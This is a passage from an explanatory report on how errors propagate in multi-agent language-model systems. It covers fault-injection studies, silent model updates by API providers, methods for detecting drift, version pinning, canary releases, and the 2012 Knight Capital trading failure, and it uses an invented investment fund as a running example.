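When Jamshidi and colleagues followed claims from one agent to the next in their experiment, they classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 11.4% as deleted and only 7.3% as worse. In another 3.8%, an agent had damaged or needlessly removed a sound claim. Deleting a doubtful sentence may improve an essay on black holes, but the fund's valuation agent can't judge whether a share is cheap without its price.

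The agents also had much more freedom to revise than the agents in the financial pipeline. Each received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The models had presumably learned about photosynthesis in training, so they could use that knowledge to replace a false claim. An analyst agent that receives a wrong cost figure for Boeing, but not the filing, has little information to correct it with.

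Another problem is that the chains switched models between agents. GPT-5.3's overall average score equals the average for first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for third agents, so GPT-5.3 almost certainly always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. Part of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 may therefore be due to LLaMA-3-70B scoring lower than GPT-5.3 on this measure.

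A separate comparison of model orders helps separate the effect of changing models from that of repeated revision. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 on average as the first agent, and 0.326 or 0.338 as the last of three, depending on the order of the other two. With the model held fixed, the score fell by about a fifth instead of a third. Factual accuracy hardly changed, at 0.792 when GPT-5.3 went first and 0.789 or 0.791 when it went last. The apparent trade-off between less hallucination and lower accuracy may be due more to the change of model than to repeated revision.

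These chains probably do correct some errors, but a single agent that could look up documents was more accurate, scoring 0.815 against 0.769 for the three-agent chain.

### Messages that arrive damaged

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when messages between agents go missing, arrive late or lose part of their content. They ran more than 29,000 tests on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, repairing software and office work. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of faults in agent networks, including communication faults.

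Zhou and colleagues introduced faults when an agent requested work, when a tool returned a result, and when a worker agent handed its evidence to the agent that would check or use it. They dropped messages, delayed them past a deadline, replayed old ones, removed part of the content, or changed its meaning. The fault took effect in 15,882 runs of the main experiment, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

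Every one of these runs had a fault by design, so that rate doesn't show how often ordinary systems fail. The runs are more informative about which failures go unnoticed. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate warning. The share was 76.2% when content was partly missing, 26.3% when its meaning had changed, and zero when the evidence failed to arrive or missed its deadline. A missing message stops the work, but the next agent can mistake an incomplete message for a normal one.

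In one example, a task on a forum website, the worker agent's message lacked three required pieces of evidence, but it was still readable and the verifier agent accepted it. Although the final answer was correct, Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because their tasks could also require supporting evidence. Some silent failures are therefore correct answers without proper support. These still matter if somebody later has to audit the decision, but they are less serious than a wrong purchase.

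Ordinary network faults caused less trouble of this kind. In a separate test with 3,600 faulty runs, 36.0% showed none of the symptoms the researchers tracked. Corrupted data packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message. Network software can check that data arrived as sent, but it can't check whether a well-formed sentence is true.

The most harmful fault depended on the task. In one arrangement of agents, changing the meaning of the evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Removing part of the evidence caused 53.0% of the shopping runs and all the software repairs to fail. A company that tests its network with only one kind of error could easily misjudge how robust the network is.

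### A second path for the evidence

Zhou and colleagues compared three arrangements of agents. In the sequential one, a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision agent work in a line. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor assigns the work and checks the results. The flat arrangement is the sequential line plus a direct link from the worker to the decision agent.

When a fault took effect, the flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The flat teams' advantage depended on where the fault struck, because their extra link carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. Five of the six faults in the main experiment struck at the evidence handoff, where that copy helps. When the evidence failed to arrive there, the flat arrangement raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When the fault came earlier, before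 the worker had its evidence ready, the difference was under one point.

In the website administration tasks, agents called tools repeatedly, so they sometimes got another result after losing one. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that had lost a tool result. In 82 of them, a later message contained another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the final evidence was lost instead, no tool call followed and no team succeeded.

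Changing the model helped much less than switching to the flat arrangement. In a matched set of 1,408 faulty cases, switching between DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while the flat arrangement fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. The gap depends on the kind of fault, because no model can use evidence it doesn't receive. A better model might help far more with mistakes in reasoning.

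The extra link barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Since the flat teams failed much less often overall, over half of their failures were silent.

### Repairing a handoff

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of repair. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates, which doesn't help if a message's content is wrong. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent and fetches it again if it isn't, which doesn't help if the instruction to act never arrived. In the main test of these repairs, the first kind rescued 67.9% of 106 failures and the second rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap.

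On forum tasks with partly missing evidence, the second repair raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault. It did not fix the agents' other mistakes. Fetching the evidence again only when a check failed, instead of every time, saved two web requests per normal run, or about 13–15% of the total.

The researchers then tested the repairs in sets of 18 runs, letting the fault spread to the recovery messages. The repairs rescued all 18 sequential runs when the fault affected only the first handoff, but none when it also affected the new copies of the evidence. The flat teams succeeded in all 18 runs until the fault reached every path, and then they failed in all 18. Resending corrupted evidence repeats the error, so a repair has to get the evidence from the original source.

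A correct final result can also hide a bad handoff. In one test, the flat teams finished every task despite the faults, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The repairs eliminated these errors without changing the success rate. A company that measures only finished tasks would see no benefit from the repairs, even though its unrepaired team would be at risk of failing as soon as it lost the second path.

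### The 17.2, the 4.4 and the 4.6%

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. It reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator reduces this to 4.4 times. It also reports that independent teams raised the factual error rate by 4.6%, which is a different measure from error amplification.

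The 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" factors, which are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's records. Kim, Gu and colleagues also give a task-level factor, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, of about 1.1 to 1.3. The 4.6% refers to factual mistakes, which independent teams made at 1.046 times the rate of a single agent.

The 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agents failed 53.4% of their tasks and 17.2 times that would be over 900%. The last column below uses the average success rates to compare failures directly.

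| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents debating as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchanges | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Even the 17.2 figure is weak evidence about cascades. The independent agents never read one another's work, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them, so one agent's mistake can end up in the combined answer but can't mislead another agent. The trace-level factor also had no statistically significant effect of its own on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

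Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in the three kinds of team whose agents checked or challenged one another, so the same study contains evidence of both correction and amplification. The task-level and factual measures are the best guide to whether the final answer is likely to be wrong, and the effects on those measures are modest.

The averages don't show how much results varied between tasks. A central coordinator improved results on financial research by 80.8%, because the agents could study news, filings and operations separately and then combine what they found. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

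### Delays and benchmark failures

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, inserted a single one-second delay and measured how much longer the whole run took. In a simple network of two agents, the run took between 1.05 and 1.30 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger team of agents that designs, writes and tests software, it took 48 seconds longer when they delayed a model call and 59 seconds longer when they delayed a message.

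Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small disturbance cascading through the team, but chance may explain much of it. Run times vary even without a delay, because the same task can take a different course each time. If one run happens to take a minute longer than another, dividing that minute by a one-second delay gives an amplification of 60. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6, which suggests that a few unusually long runs pulled up the averages.

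Their tasks came from ProgramDev, a benchmark of 30 programming tasks that they credit to *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The high failure rates in that earlier paper show how particular frameworks performed on test tasks, though people often repeat them as if they described agents in production. A company's own system may do better or worse.

### What decides whether an error grows

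An agent can correct an error only if it has another source of correct information. The agents that wrote about photosynthesis probably used their own knowledge, the website administrators had another table of data, and the flat teams had an undamaged copy. The reviewer in the financial pipeline had no such source. *Visual Multi-Agent System* describes a similar problem in networks that work with images, where later agents amplify an early error because they rely too heavily on text to convey what an image shows.

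An agent may have the right information and still not use it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that a model's early mistake can lead it into further mistakes that it would not otherwise make. An agent that answers correctly alone may also give in to a confident team. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, report that message framing and the strength of the apparent consensus flipped correct answers to wrong ones at rates of 44–98%. Models without the usual training on human preferences also switched to wrong answers, so this training does not seem to be the cause.

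Whether an agent catches an error also depends on its instructions. The fund's order agent could have seen the real price when it placed the order, but its instructions didn't require it to compare that price with the $5.00 in the proposal. Errors also have to be corrected once they are found. The final check in the financial pipeline found errors that nobody could correct at that point, and even the handoff checks often led an agent to delete a figure instead of replacing it.

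The studies disagree mostly because their agents worked under different conditions. Errors tend to shrink when agents can consult independent information and are free to revise, but tend to persist when each agent must build on the previous one's output without access to the source.

### What checks at a handoff add

The simplest check uses a schema, a formal list of the fields a message must contain and the type of value each can hold. A schema check takes little compute and needs no language model. It should catch messages like the one with three missing pieces of evidence, and partly missing content was the largest source of silent failures in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. But like other ordinary software checks, it would accept the fund's $5.00 and most changes of meaning.

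A provenance record lists the source of each figure, such as the filing and the page. A later agent can use it to return to the source, which the successful repairs required. If the fund's data agent misread a correct market feed, the risk agent could follow the record, reread the feed and find $50.00. If the feed itself was wrong, the risk agent would find the same wrong number, and only a second source would help. Singh and Pawar did not test handoffs with structured fields or citations, which they name as an open question, so the evidence for provenance records is indirect.

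A second model can detect errors that schemas and number-matching programs miss. In Singh and Pawar's first experiment, adding the GPT-4o auditor to the number-matching program raised detection from 91.9% to 97.7% in the researcher agent's output, and from 67.1% to 76.3% in the final report. They give no false-alarm rate for the auditor, so it is unclear how many correct figures someone would have to recheck. A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first, as the research on correlated errors found.

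It is most useful against logic hallucinations, such as the earlier report that profit had recovered. A schema check would accept that message, and a provenance record would trace it to two correct percentages. Kim, Gu and colleagues found a logical contradiction rate of 9.1% in teams with a central coordinator, compared with 12.3–18.7% for single agents. But teams that combined a coordinator with direct exchanges between agents made more numerical errors than single agents, because rounding mistakes spread from one agent to another. For arithmetic, it is safer to have ordinary code repeat the calculation.

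## Language models that change without notice

The experiments in the previous section altered data and messages but kept the agents' models the same. In a deployed system, the model can change too. A company that rents a language model calls it by name through an API, a programming interface reached over the internet, and the provider controls what runs under that name.

### What can change behind a name

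The model is only one part of the system that answers a request. The right-hand column shows how a change to each part might affect the invented fund.

| Part | What it is | What a change might do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | The valuation agent fills in a missing debt figure instead of stopping |
| Quantisation | Storing the weights less precisely, to save money | The risk agent narrowly approves an order that it used to reject |
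| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before each request | A new limit on length makes the valuation agent drop its caveats |
| Safety classifier | A filter that blocks some requests or answers | The risk agent no longer assesses arms manufacturers |
| Routing | The choice of server or model for each request | Some requests go to servers set up for other work |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model and pick each word | A stray character appears in a price |

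Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list several other parts of an AI system that can change, including the tools available to the model and the amount of computing it can use for an answer. They point out that current AI rules mostly concern the model's weights, while many changes happen elsewhere in the system.

Changes in output format are usually the easiest to notice. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, one wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and one wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data. These were known to be different models, but an unannounced update could have similar effects. If an update moves the price to a different place in the output, the fund's software will probably stop, and somebody will investigate.

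The effect of a new refusal depends on how the next agent handles it. Suppose the risk agent declines to assess an arms manufacturer. If the order agent waits for explicit approval, the fund misses a trade. If it buys unless it receives an objection, it buys the shares as if the risk agent had approved them.

A change that moves scores across a decision threshold is harder to spot. Suppose the risk agent scores each purchase from 0 to 100, and the order agent buys anything that scores below 60. The old model scored shares in a certain type of small company at about 62, and the new one scores them at about 58. Both scores are defensible, and the format hasn't changed. But the fund now buys shares it used to reject, and a check for wrong figures would find none.

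### Announced, unannounced and accidental changes

Providers make some changes openly. Google's documentation, which Abraham and Bucknall quote, says that one kind of Gemini model name always points to the latest stable version. Customers who use that name have in effect agreed to automatic updates.

Customers can miss even an announced change. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company explained the change in a message inside the product and reversed it in April after complaints. A company running the agent unattended might easily have missed the message.

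Unannounced changes are harder to document because outsiders have to infer them. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked hosting companies about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some changes are made without the company's approval. The paper lists three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached people using xAI's Grok chatbot on X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

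Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three accidental changes to how its models behaved. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. An older workaround had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

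Suppose each of the fund's four agents had made one request to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. If the routing fault struck requests independently, it had about a 50% chance (1 − 0.84⁴) of hitting at least one of them. The routing was actually "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it. If the system treated the four agents as one user, the fault would have hit fewer of the fund's runs but could have affected several agents in the same run.

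The faults lasted for weeks even though Anthropic tests its releases and gives them to small groups first. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms varied so much between platforms that the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

The 2026 post-mortem describes two changes besides the lower reasoning effort. Anthropic meant to clear an agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic also added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. The company found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but two models later scored 3% lower on one test in a broader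 set. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

These three changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that developers use to build their own agents, but not the API. A developer could therefore have called an unchanged model and still ended up with a worse agent.

Anthropic wrote both reports and chose which faults to explain, but the reports identify causes that customers probably couldn't have found themselves.

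### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard to measure how much outsiders can find out about such changes. It has 29 questions about version names, release notes, differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, model retirement, links to safety evaluations, reproducible answers and outside monitoring. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models, and scored seven hosting companies on four further questions.

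The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it, so its share of the available points (62.9%) was slightly higher than OpenAI's (62.2%).

| What outsiders can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
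| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can call | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the versions that general names currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Version pinning means calling one fixed, dated version of a model instead of a name that can point to newer ones. All nine providers use versioned names, but only five document a version that customers can pin. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Release notes cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models. Only three or four of the nine document changes in behaviour (the paper gives both figures).

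The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. When an API returns a version name, the customer has to trust the provider that this version produced the answer. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while its customers can call a version dated 7 August 2025. Abraham and Bucknall found no public document linking the names in the report to the dated version. Even if there were one, outsiders couldn't verify that the system prompt and classifiers in use matched those in the evaluation.

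The hosting company Replicate provides a stronger link by identifying each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that they are still calling the deployment they tested. Contracts can limit other checks, because six of the nine providers' terms forbid benchmarking or might discourage it.

One person assigned all the scores. The co-author later checked whether the evidence supported them but didn't score the providers independently, so it is unclear how much a second rater's scores would have differed. The evidence came only from public documents and ordinary API access. A low score therefore means outsiders can't confirm good practice, though the company may still follow it internally. The scorecard also doesn't measure how often models change.

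### What outsiders have measured

The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. The study is weak evidence about silent updates because, as Chauvin and colleagues note, the versions were openly different, though Chishti and colleagues cite the result as a change without a new version.

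Critics also objected to how the study measured quality. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the June version added formatting marks around its code, which made even correct code fail the test. The drop therefore didn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The difference between a formatting error and a coding error matters less in an agent network that passes code directly to another program, because the formatting can still stop the code from running.

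Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes to models whose names stayed the same. For more than four months in 2025, they sent hourly queries to 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider serves a particular model. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and zero at OpenAI, but they monitored OpenAI for only 6.9 endpoint-years in total, so the true rate there could still be as high as about 0.4.

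Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved models with public weights. Publishing the weights does little to keep a model stable if the customer relies on another company to run it. No provider confirmed any of the changes, and one was probably a superficial adjustment to how the software turned the model's output into text, so the 37 aren't a count of harmful changes.

More recent studies suggest that even pinned versions can behave differently over time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026, using identical prompts. In each test, the model was called 5,400 times to decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The prompts varied the founder's name, pronouns and university. Both times, the model gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the gap was about a fifth smaller in the second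 test.

A shift like this could change the fund's purchases without producing any malformed messages. But Facchini couldn't identify the cause. The software didn't record which model answered in 2025, so the evidence that it was the same version comes from the saved code that made the calls.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the answers that a Claude model gave in June and August 2026 under a name that Anthropic documents as a fixed version. One component of the measured bias had halved while a related one hadn't changed, so a single overall score could have hidden the difference. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of repeated runs, but it did so in every run in the configuration that the researchers later recovered. They conclude that a model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed.

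*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more dramatic change in an experiment on agents that adapt to an evaluator's preferences. With a pinned version of GPT-4o, the measured influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. They say that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but this seems too strong, because eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the software that ran or scored the experiment.

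An agent that searches the web can also change its answers because the world has changed, even if its model stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots before the American midterm elections. For Gemini and the Claude models, scores for presidential actions differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points after 25 days, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 between these and other models on the same day. Mistral's drift reached 1.0 after a change of system. The chatbots could search the web, so the news may have caused some of the drift.

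### How to detect a change

To detect a change, a company can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. Answers can differ even if the model hasn't changed, so the company first needs to know how much they normally vary. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Kaplan notes that in the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases when asked again.

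The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 2% of its tasks, and its owner wants to know if that has risen to 5%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of prompts needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Putting in 0.02 and 0.05 gives about 585, and a slightly more exact formula gives 588. The owner therefore needs about 590 prompts per version. They should be 590 different prompts, because repeating 59 prompts ten times each would reveal much less about other tasks.

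Detecting rare faults requires a larger sample. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, the chance of missing it in n requests is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 requests. A test with 590 prompts has only a 45% chance of encountering the fault. Seeing the fault once doesn't show that it is new, because the previous version might have had it too.

A test like this can easily miss a partial failure such as Anthropic's routing error, which at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. If half of the affected answers were wrong, raising the overall error rate from 2.0% to 2.4%, then by the same formula it would take about 21,000 prompts for each version to detect the increase reliably.

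Daily tests of an unchanged model at a 5% significance level would also raise about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter level reduces that number, but each test then needs more prompts to detect the same change.

Companies can also compare the style of the answers, which doesn't require a list of correct ones. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) scored texts on features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They compared the scores from two samples using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Testing more features makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent features, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of failing at least one test at the 5% level. Testing each feature at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20) keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

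Dima and colleagues found that simple text features could distinguish between language models. But they compared openly different models, which are probably easier to tell apart than two versions of one model separated by a small update. A change in style also may have no effect on an agent's decisions.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers cost as well as false alarms and missed changes. The method Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor the 189 endpoints is very cheap. Before a model picks a token, it gives each possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The monitor repeatedly sends the letter "x", requests one token each time, and averages the log probability of each candidate token. It then measures how much these averages changed between two periods.

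To test whether the difference between the two sets of answers was larger than chance would produce, the researchers mixed the sets and split them at random many times. If random splits rarely produced such a large difference, the model had probably changed. For live monitoring, they used a more cautious rule, comparing two neighbouring periods of 24 samples and reporting a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

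In tests on deliberately modified models, this method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time. A test based on 100 algebra questions did so 87.8% of the time. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year with this method and $332 with the algebra test.

The cheap method doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters, and it can miss changes that appear only later in an answer. Only 23% of the working endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues checked on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it requires. Where the method is available, it is a good first alarm, and the owner can run the 590 prompts when it detects a change.

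### Regression tests and compatibility gates

A regression test repeats earlier tasks to see if something that used to work has broken. Chishti and colleagues suggest that companies write down what their application needs from a model, such as valid data formats or code that passes security tests. The companies would then group the regression tests by risk and block an upgrade if any group scores below its minimum. Chishti and colleagues call this a compatibility gate.

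Separate limits matter because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the fund runs 400 general prompts and 50 prompts about price formats. The old model fails 20 general prompts and no format prompts, while the new one fails 8 general prompts and 5 format prompts. The overall error rate falls from 4.4% to 2.9%, but the error rate on price formats rises from zero to 10%.

A small set of tests can't establish that a model's failure rate is very low. If 25 different prompts all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at the upper 95% confidence limit. If 590 all pass, that limit falls to about 0.5%. Chishti and colleagues call their test of 25 prompts exploratory. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that a silent infrastructure change was responsible. But their results also varied between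 repeated runs, so the failure may have been due to chance.

The tests should use the same settings as the live agents. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and gradually increased the harmful share. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely shifted until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share rose. If the fund tests its agents with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money, the test results may not apply.

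A network also needs tests of the complete workflow. A new version of the risk agent might produce valid scores that don't fit the order agent's old threshold, and testing the two agents separately could miss this.

Tests run before an upgrade can block only upgrades that the company chooses to make. If the provider changes what runs under a model name already in use, the agents are using the new version before any test begins. Scheduled tests can still limit the damage if a failed test triggers a response, such as stopping the agents or switching them to another model. The backup model needs to be tested in advance too, because its effect on the agents is otherwise also unknown.

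### Canary releases

A canary release gives a change to a small share of traffic first and widens it only if measurements stay within limits. This protects most users while the company gathers evidence, but a small share takes time to produce enough data. If the fund makes 1,000 decisions a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, it needs about 12 days to collect 590 decisions. It needs about 60 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000 decisions.

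The fund also has to learn which of those decisions were wrong. Anthropic's canary groups didn't help much in 2025 because its measurements missed the decline. After its problems in 2026, the company promised broader tests, longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the models' intelligence.

In an agent network, the canary should cover a whole run. Otherwise, a new data agent that handles only 5% of requests could still write wrong prices into records that all the old agents use. Upgrading one agent at a time also reduces the risk of a common-mode failure, provided the others are still running the old version.

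### What pinning misses

A provider can change many agents overnight by pointing a general model name at a newer model. Pinning agents to a specific version protects against this and gives the company time to test a new version before adopting it. Pinning is usually better than calling the latest version automatically, though a pinned model may keep faults that newer versions have fixed.

Even when a model's version is pinned, the serving software, the safety classifiers and the amount of reasoning the model does may still change. The software a company uses to build its agents can change too, unless its version is pinned separately. Two providers can also serve the same model differently. Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

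A pinned version also won't remain available forever. Facchini tested four models in September 2025, and three of them became unavailable through the same services within a three-week period in 2026. Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the access path Facchini had used on 14 May, Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. If the fund had pinned those models for three of its agents, it would have had to replace all three models at about the same time.

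According to Facchini, providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and missed their own notice periods in both cases that could be checked. Sometimes a model's old name still works after the model is replaced. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented this change, but software that still used the old name would have received answers from a different model without an error message.

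A replacement model needs its own tests. Facchini found that later models from the same providers still favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts. In one model, the preference showed mainly in whether it invested at all, so a test that measured only the size of investments could have missed it.

Retirement dates can also differ between services. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API 143 days before the date listed by Amazon's hosting service, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Moving to another host can therefore let a company use a model for longer, although the filters and other settings may differ. A company can avoid forced retirement by running a model with public weights on its own computers. It then controls every change, but becomes responsible for faults in the serving software.

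### Has a silent update caused a cascade?

None of the studies or post-mortems described here traces a cascade through a network of agents to a silent update. They document changed answers, faulty servers and single agents that worked less well. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) includes silent updates by providers in its classification of AI failures, but that doesn't show that one has caused such a cascade.

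The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that silent updates don't cause cascades. Bajaj estimates that monitoring missed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents, and a silent update is especially hard to identify afterwards. Investigators would need to know which model version and settings were used for each request, and what each agent passed on. They would also need the old version to see if it would have behaved differently, but the provider may have retired it.

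An update could also help an error spread without creating one, as when the fund's risk agent lost its check against the previous day's price. In the model by Xie and colleagues, an error dies out in a ring of agents if they drop it more readily than they adopt it. Suppose they drop it 10% of the time and adopt it 8% of the time. If an update raises the adoption rate to 12%, the same kind of error would spread instead of dying out. Investigators could trace a wrong price to its source, the data agent, but they could easily miss the update that allowed it to spread.

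## Evidence from automated trading

The experiments with planted errors took place in test systems, where mistakes harmed nobody, but financial markets provide detailed records of automated systems that failed with real money. US regulators closely investigated two such failures, the "flash crash" of May 2010 and the losses of the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Both cases show what happens when software acts on a mistake faster than people can step in, and which limits would have stopped it. Neither involved language models. The programs followed fixed rules written by people, so these cases can't show how often an AI agent makes mistakes.

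### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

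The fault was in an order router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, if someone had switched Power Peg on, it would have kept trading after the customer's order was complete.

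In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

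The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS. Without that message, the router kept trading until something stopped it, whereas in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues a missing message usually stopped the work.

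The staged installation gave Knight little chance to spot the problem. The exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August, so the servers presumably received no flagged customer orders before then. The installation resembled a canary release, which produces evidence only if the new code does real work during the trial.

### Unread warnings and a harmful rollback

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

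When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that normally held mismatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the router. Its monitoring screen didn't show account limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

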